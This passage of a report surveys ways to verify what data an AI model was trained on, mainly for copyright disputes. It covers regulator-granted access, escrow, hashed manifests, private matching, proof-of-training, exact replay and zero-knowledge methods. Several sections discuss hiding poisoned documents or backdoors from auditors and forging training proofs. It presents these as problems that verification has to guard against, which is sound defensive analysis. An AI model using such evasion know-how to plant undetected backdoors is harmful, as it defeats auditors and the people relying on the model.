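A researcher applies to a national regulator, normally the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who funds the work, can keep the data secure, and needs the data for the project. The applicant must also promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request with a deadline. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade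 secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide the data or a suitable substitute, and the regulator then decides.

This procedure deals with several problems that the other routes leave open. The regulator, not the company, decides who gets access, and a company that raises a security concern has to offer an alternative. The regulator can match the type of access to the data's sensitivity, for instance by allowing analysis only inside a secure environment like those that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for virus data.

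The scheme does not cover AI training corpora as such, and if it did, the publisher would be excluded because of its commercial interest. But researchers with that kind of access to a corpus could estimate what share of its books came from pirate sites, and publish the figure without revealing any titles or addresses. They could also check how much illegal material had got past the filters, as Thiel did with LAION-5B. The piracy estimate would give thousands of publishers a reason to investigate, though it would not prove any one publisher's claim.

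Such schemes take time to set up. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, but researchers could not apply for internal data under its detailed rules until October 2025. A developer might delete a corpus, or replace it several times, in less than three years.

### Escrow

Software companies have used escrow for decades. A bank that runs its payments on a supplier's program usually has the finished program but not the source code needed to repair it. If the supplier went bankrupt, the bank couldn't fix the program. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an independent agent, under a contract that says when the agent can release it, such as after a bankruptcy or a failure to maintain the program. The customer often pays, because escrow protects it. Agents also sell checks on the deposit, from listing the files to building a working program from them.

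A training data deposit would have to work differently, because the publisher only wants to know whether the corpus contains its books. The holder would therefore mostly search the deposit rather than release it. The developer would deposit its data, or a manifest of it, by the day the model went on sale. The publisher would prove that it owns the rights to its titles and submit passages from them, and the holder would search for the passages and tell the publisher whether each book was in the deposit. If the terms allowed it, the holder could add the source and date of each copy. If the case went to court, a judge could order the holder to release the relevant entries to both sides' experts.

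The material a developer deposits determines which questions the holder can answer. A manifest of web addresses would be small, but the holder could not search it for a passage of text. The full text of the Olmo 3 mix, at about four characters per token, would take up roughly 24 terabytes and fit on a few hard drives. Video collections would be far larger. With the text alone, the holder could find a novel but might not be able to tell whether the copy came from a pirate site.

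The closest published proposal for the EU is Margoni and King's "confidential layer". Developers would submit a declaration for every trade secret they claim and give the authorities sensitive annexes, such as the exact composition of their private datasets, to check but not publish. Regulators or approved outsiders could inspect these annexes in a secure environment. The authority would publish anonymised decisions on which secrecy claims it had accepted, so that developers could not keep making claims it had already rejected.

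Margoni and King also think there would be less to protect than developers suggest. They argue that a large collection of public web pages rarely qualifies as a trade secret, though the rules for selecting the pages might, and so might a specialised collection such as labelled medical images. This agrees with the evidence on how rivals copy models. A deposit meant for copyright searches could leave out the filter rules and how often each document was repeated in training.

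The holder might be a commercial escrow agent, a collecting society or a public body. Some proposals would make the EU Intellectual Property Office, which registers trade marks and designs, the trusted intermediary. Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal (2025), in *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality*, suggest nearly the reverse of escrow. Publishers would put fingerprints of their works in a shared database, and developers would check their training data against it. The corpus would stay with the developer, but publishers would still have to trust the developer's matching.

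Software customers can make escrow a condition of purchase. The publisher buys nothing from the developer, so it has no such leverage, and a developer with something to hide will not deposit its data voluntarily. A law or a court settlement would probably have to require escrow for training data.

A store holding ten developers' corpora would also be a target for thieves. It would contain users' conversations, pirated books, personal details and perhaps undetected illegal images, and somebody who broke in could take all of it at once. The holder could limit the damage by storing each deposit separately and keeping it offline between searches. It could also refuse to accept the lists of material that filters had rejected, which copyright searches don't need and which would be the most dangerous part if stolen. Alternatively, the data could stay with the developer, and the holder's staff could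 search it there. This avoids the extra copy but brings back the problem the newspapers had with OpenAI's machines.

The holder would need engineers as well as storage, because someone has to decide what counts as a match and which stage of training to search. A trade mark office has little experience of this. The work is also much easier to describe in a contract than to do consistently for developers whose data is in different formats.

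Cost could exclude the people least able to sue. If a search cost €5,000 however many titles it covered, our publisher would pay about 12 cents per book, while the author of a single novel would pay the full €5,000. Proving ownership also takes an individual much more effort per title than it takes a publisher's rights department. A law could make searches free below a certain number of works, with developers paying for them, or let collecting societies submit requests for all their members. Bloggers and photographers, few of whom belong to a society or have a catalogue, would still find the system hard to use.

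The most serious weakness of escrow is that the holder can search only what the developer deposits. A developer that trained on a pirate library could leave it out, and the holder would then unknowingly give wrong answers about whether those works were used. Software escrow agents can test a deposit by building the program from it, but retraining a model to test a corpus would be too expensive and inexact.

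Simpler checks would catch some omissions. The escrow holder could compare the size of the deposit with the number of tokens in the developer's training logs. It could also ask the model to continue passages from well-known books, then check that the deposit includes any book the model recites at length. Heavy fines and whistleblowers would make omissions riskier for the developer. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a deposit since a certain date, but the developer could have left out a library of pirated books before then.

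## Hashed manifests and cryptographic proofs

A developer can commit to one version of its manifest without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short number computed from the list. If the developer later changes an entry, the published hash will no longer match the manifest. The Olmo team used hashes for a different purpose, to find duplicate pages.

### One number for a billion documents

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and the only practical way to recover a file from its hash is to guess the file, hash the guess and compare the hashes.

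A list of hashes for a billion documents takes 32 gigabytes, but a hash tree reduces it to a single hash. Suppose a corpus has four documents, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, does the same with C and D, and hashes those two results together. This last hash, called the root, depends on all four documents, so changing a comma in C would change it.

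To prove later that C was on the list, the developer provides the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. Anyone who has C can hash it, combine it with those two values and check that the result matches the published root. The number of hashes in the proof is the base-2 logarithm of the number of documents, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, so proving that one document is on a list of a billion takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. For the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix, it would take 32.

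In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer hashes each example together with its source, licence and processing record. A tree of these hashes could help the novelist who wrote *The Ferry Clerk* more than a plain membership query, because the developer could prove which copy of the novel it had listed.

If the developer posts the root to a public log that nobody can edit, the root proves that the list existed in that form by the posting date. A developer sued in 2028 could not drop a pirate library from its 2026 list without being detected. But the root, like an escrow deposit, does not prove that the list was complete or that the model trained on the listed documents.

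It is easier to prove that a hash is in the manifest than to prove that it is absent. If the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree, it can prove absence by showing the two neighbouring entries that the hash would fall between. Somebody must first check that the list is sorted, because otherwise the hash could be elsewhere in it.

### Detecting altered data

People who download an image dataset can use hashes to detect swapped pictures, the defence Carlini and colleagues recommended. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) automates the check for a whole dataset. The training program checks the data against a published root hash before loading it, and stops if they don't match.

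*AI Data Security*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, announces guidance that the agency issued in 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the guidance advises organisations to use hashes to detect changes in stored or transmitted data, and digital signatures to authenticate revisions. A digital signature shows who approved a file, which a hash alone does not.

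These checks detect only changes made after somebody computed the hash. If an attacker posts poisoned text before the crawler arrives, the developer will compute a valid hash of it. An image that a website has recompressed will fail the check, so a downloader who discards mismatched files loses some harmless data.

### What a public hashed manifest gives away

Publishing every hash, not just the root, would let the novelist search for her book without asking the developer. But the hashes won't match if her file differs from the developer's by one character, and developers normally convert and clean books before training.

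One solution is to hash passages instead of whole files. If the developer hashed every run of 50 consecutive words, a 120,000-word novel would produce nearly 120,000 hashes, which would take up about five times as much space as the novel. To save space, the developer could keep only the hashes divisible by 100. The novelist can apply the same rule, so both sides would keep the same hashes for any passage they share. Her novel would then have about 1,200 hashes, and the hashes for the whole Olmo 3 mix would take up roughly 1.5 terabytes.

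If a scanned copy has one wrong word in every hundred, spread at random, about 60% of its 50-word passages would be intact, so roughly 730 of the 1,200 hashes would match. With one wrong word in twenty, about 90 would match. A review that quoted 200 words of the novel would match only one or two. A threshold of 20 matches would separate the scanned copies from the review, but a book that reprints a long public-domain text could exceed it if the novel quotes the same text, even if the book contains none of her own writing. Translations and paraphrases would match none of the hashes.

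Hashing does not hide entries that can be guessed. About 400 million domain names are registered worldwide, and lists of most of them are easy to get. One processor core can compute at least a million short hashes per second, so it could hash every domain name in under seven minutes. A graphics card would need a fraction of a second. A developer that published its domain list in hashed form would in effect be publishing the list itself. One core could hash every ten-digit phone number in less than three hours.

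A novel is too long to guess, so its hash is useful only to people who already have the text, but rivals and attackers often have it. A rival could crawl a website, hash its pages and count how many are in the manifest, which would reveal whether the site was a source and something about its share of the corpus. It could also learn from the missing pages what the developer's filter rejects, although differences in cleaning would make this less accurate. An attacker could check whether pages it planted are in the manifest, as with membership queries.

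Publishing hashes of the papers that a weapons filter removed would be more dangerous than publishing hashes of ordinary training data, because someone with a large collection of biology papers could hash them all and find the ones on the list. Hashes of ordinary training data have a safety benefit, because child protection organisations could compare them with their own hashes of known abuse images without seeing the rest of the data.

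### Limiting who can look things up

A keyed hash mixes a secret number, the key, into the calculation. Without the key, nobody can hash a list of domain names and compare the results with the manifest. A trusted third party, such as an escrow holder, would hold the key and answer requests. It would see every request, though, and if the key leaked, anyone with the manifest could recover all the guessable entries. Splitting the key between two organisations would make a leak less likely.

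In private matching, two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. A publisher scrambles its hashes with a secret number and sends them to the developer, which scrambles them again with its own secret number and returns them. The developer also scrambles its own hashes and sends them to the publisher, which scrambles them again. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a passage that both sides have ends up with the same value in both lists, while everything else looks random. The publisher learns which of its passages match, and the developer learns only how many the publisher submitted.

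Neither side can tell whether the other used an honest list. A rival posing as a publisher could submit pages it had scraped, so the developer would still need to check who was asking. The developer could also publish a root beforehand and prove that it used the same list for matching, though this takes more computation.

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to publish only the root and open individual entries when a judge or auditor demands it. The developer adds a random number to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can work out even a domain name by hashing guesses. In *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training done by somebody else, the trainer publishes roots for the data and the starting model, and checkers later ask it to open randomly chosen stretches of the training run. The checkers can see the data in those stretches.

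| Design | What the publisher learns | What the developer learns | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hashed manifest | Whether any text it has is listed | Nothing about who searched | The same as the publisher |
| Keyed hashes with a third party | Yes or no for its own titles | Only what the third party passes on | The third party sees the requests and answers |
| Private matching | Which of its passages match | How many passages the publisher submitted | Nothing |
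| Root opened on challenge | The opened entries, with proof that they were on the list by a certain date | Which work is in dispute | Everyone sees the root; the judge or auditor sees the opened entries |

A publisher with 40,000 titles would probably do best with private matching. Opening entries on challenge works well in a lawsuit, where the claimant already suspects a particular book and a judge can punish a refusal. Of the four methods, only a public hashed manifest works without anyone's cooperation after publication, but it reveals the most to rivals and attackers.

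### Linking the data to the model

All of these designs concern a list of data. To show that a model was trained on that data, the developer has to provide evidence about the training run.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To save computation, a checker repeats only the steps that changed the weights most and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. The checker has to accept small differences because processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next.

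*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a cheat can forge a proof by hiding false training steps within the differences the checker tolerates and by influencing which steps the checker chooses. These forgeries took a fraction of the computation that earlier ones needed. The paper concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how training works.

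*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme for checking what data a model was trained on. The developer hashes every document and uses the hashes to generate the random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later replaced a single document, the scheme would produce a completely different order, which would not fit the saved checkpoints.

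A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and the effect gradually fades. The checker's next step is to test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have used just before it. Choi and colleagues tried this mainly on a model with 124 million parameters trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Using 1% of the data, the new tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. They reliably detected runs in which the developer had skipped some of the declared data.

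Undeclared data is much harder to detect, because the checker doesn't know which passages to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% extra data from a code website to one stretch of training. The weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating that stretch confirmed the discrepancy. But *The Ferry Clerk* would be only 0.002% of even the small corpus in that experiment. The researchers concede that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of proving that a developer left out particular licensed works.

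The method also requires the developer to give the checker its data, weights and code, and it does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data is unknown in advance. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could give the checker only hashes and supply the full data on a secure computer during the check.

#### Repeating the training exactly

A stricter approach removes the rounding differences so that any mismatch counts as evidence of a change. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer logs how it rounded numbers, and an auditor repeats the training with the same rounding and builds a hash tree from the results. This requires an auditor with the resources to repeat the whole run.

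Gensyn, a company that builds systems for distributed training, has done this on a larger scale with a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). The team fixed the order of every addition and published its data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone can repeat a step on ordinary hardware, even an Apple laptop, and check that the result matches bit for bit. The full run took 29.5 days on 48 graphics processors and cost about five times as much as optimised training.

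Exact replay can detect a single undeclared document if someone repeats the training step that used it. The model trained on 400 billion tokens in roughly 85,000 steps, with about 4.7 million tokens per step for most of the run. If a developer hid 250 poisoned documents in 250 different steps, an auditor who repeated a random 1% of steps would very probably catch at least one. But 250 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used would fit in a single step, and if the developer put them all there, the auditor's chance of catching any would be 1%. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to divide up the work of repeating every step.

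A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, like the largest Olmo 3, would need about 300 times as much computation, even without the overhead. Zingg and colleagues consider the approach currently too inefficient for leading models, and too demanding for the people doing the checking. The method also requires publishing all the training data, so it doesn't help developers that want to keep theirs secret.

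*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method with considerably less overhead. A program running alongside the training records a fingerprint of the weights and of the data at every update, links the records in a signed chain, and repeats a random 1% of updates. Outsiders can then reliably confirm that a particular document was or was not in the training data. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method detected nearly all additions and removals large enough to matter for poisoning. For the largest model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

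The recording program runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or extract its secrets. They protect it by scrambling its code, a technique that skilled attackers have often defeated. They also describe a stronger but slower version, in which the program would prove cryptographically that it ran as intended. The low overhead applies only to the version without this proof.

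#### Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. In principle, it could convince the public that a model was trained on the data under a published root, without showing anyone the data or the weights. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), also supports audits. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask the developer to compute any agreed function.

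Proving how a large model was trained takes far too much computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report on a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small add-on to a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving a 30-day run would take more than 80 years on the same hardware, or 30 days with a thousand times as many processors. Checking a finished proof typically takes a few seconds or less, so the burden falls on the developer.

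*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts text that an auditor chooses. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text. For the parts of the calculation the team measured, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof time does not depend on the length of the training run. But the proof concerns what the model can do, so it does not establish which data the developer used.

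The remaining option is attested hardware, meaning processors with a sealed area that runs a program and signs a statement about which program ran on which data. A developer could train a model inside this area and publish a statement that includes the root of its manifest. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but users have to trust the chip maker and the seal. Zingg and colleagues report that this approach has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits.

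| Method | Largest demonstration described above | Cost | What the checker relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data | 124 million parameters in the main tests | 1.3% of training for the new tests, plus any repeated steps | Access to data, weights and code |
| Exact replay | 1.6 billion parameters | About 5 times optimised training | Public data and enough volunteers |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time | A scrambled program that the developer cannot forge |
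| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters, one step | About 1,000 times the step | Cryptography |
| Attested hardware | Small models and fine-tuning | Low compared with zero-knowledge proofs | The chip maker |

None of these methods traces synthetic data back to the works that the generating model was trained on. A developer could also certify one model and offer the public another. Proving that an answer came from the certified model takes further computation. In one system that Xia and colleagues reviewed, this took up to about 15 minutes for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

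### Testing a model without the developer's help

Some tests use only the finished model. Membership inference compares how well a model predicts a given text with how well it predicts similar texts that were not in its training data. If the model predicted the novelist's chapters much better than another writer's unpublished ones, that might suggest it had trained on hers.

Tests of whether a text was in a model's training data work badly for large language models. *Winter Soldier* cites research in which such tests did little better than chance, and notes that they usually need the model's full probabilities or weights, which commercial developers rarely provide. According to Zingg and colleagues, having the weights improves the results only marginally, though the tests work better on data from fine-tuning. Nobody knows how often the tests wrongly indicate that a text was used, because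 measuring this would require comparable texts known to be absent from the corpus. A *zkLLMPoT* proof would let a novelist obtain a correctly computed score for their book from a closed model, but the score would be just as hard to interpret.

If a model recites several pages of a novel, it was almost certainly trained on that novel, but Shen and colleagues point out that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it.

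Data owners can test whether a model trained on their work, with a known error rate, by planting marks in what they publish. The simplest mark is a random string that appears nowhere else, which the owner later tries to get the model to complete. A developer could block such strings from the model's output, so *Winter Soldier* uses a sequence that never appears in the data. The owner chooses a random prompt and reply, then uses optimisation to write other texts that teach a model to connect the two.

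Because the reply is random, the owner can calculate how likely a false alarm is. The experiments used a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, and the test counted a hit when the right token was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. An unmarked model would score a hit about once in 2,500 attempts, and five in a row about once in 90 million billion. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of the observed result occurring by chance was below 1 in 10^55.

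That model trained on 10 billion tokens, of which at most 500,000 were marks. If the marks' share of the corpus matters, even the 0.001% that was enough in a smaller test would be 60 million tokens of the Olmo 3 mix, or nearly 400 novels' worth of planted text. If the number of marked texts matters instead, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors, far less planted text might be enough. However, the team repeated its marked texts, and a developer who removes duplicates would delete most of the copies. The owner also needs to know how the developer splits text into tokens and how the model is built, and needs access to the model's most likely predictions.

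A large publisher could mark its websites in this way, but its readers would then see odd passages. *The Ferry Clerk* came out in 2015, and its author would have needed to mark it before any developer copied it.
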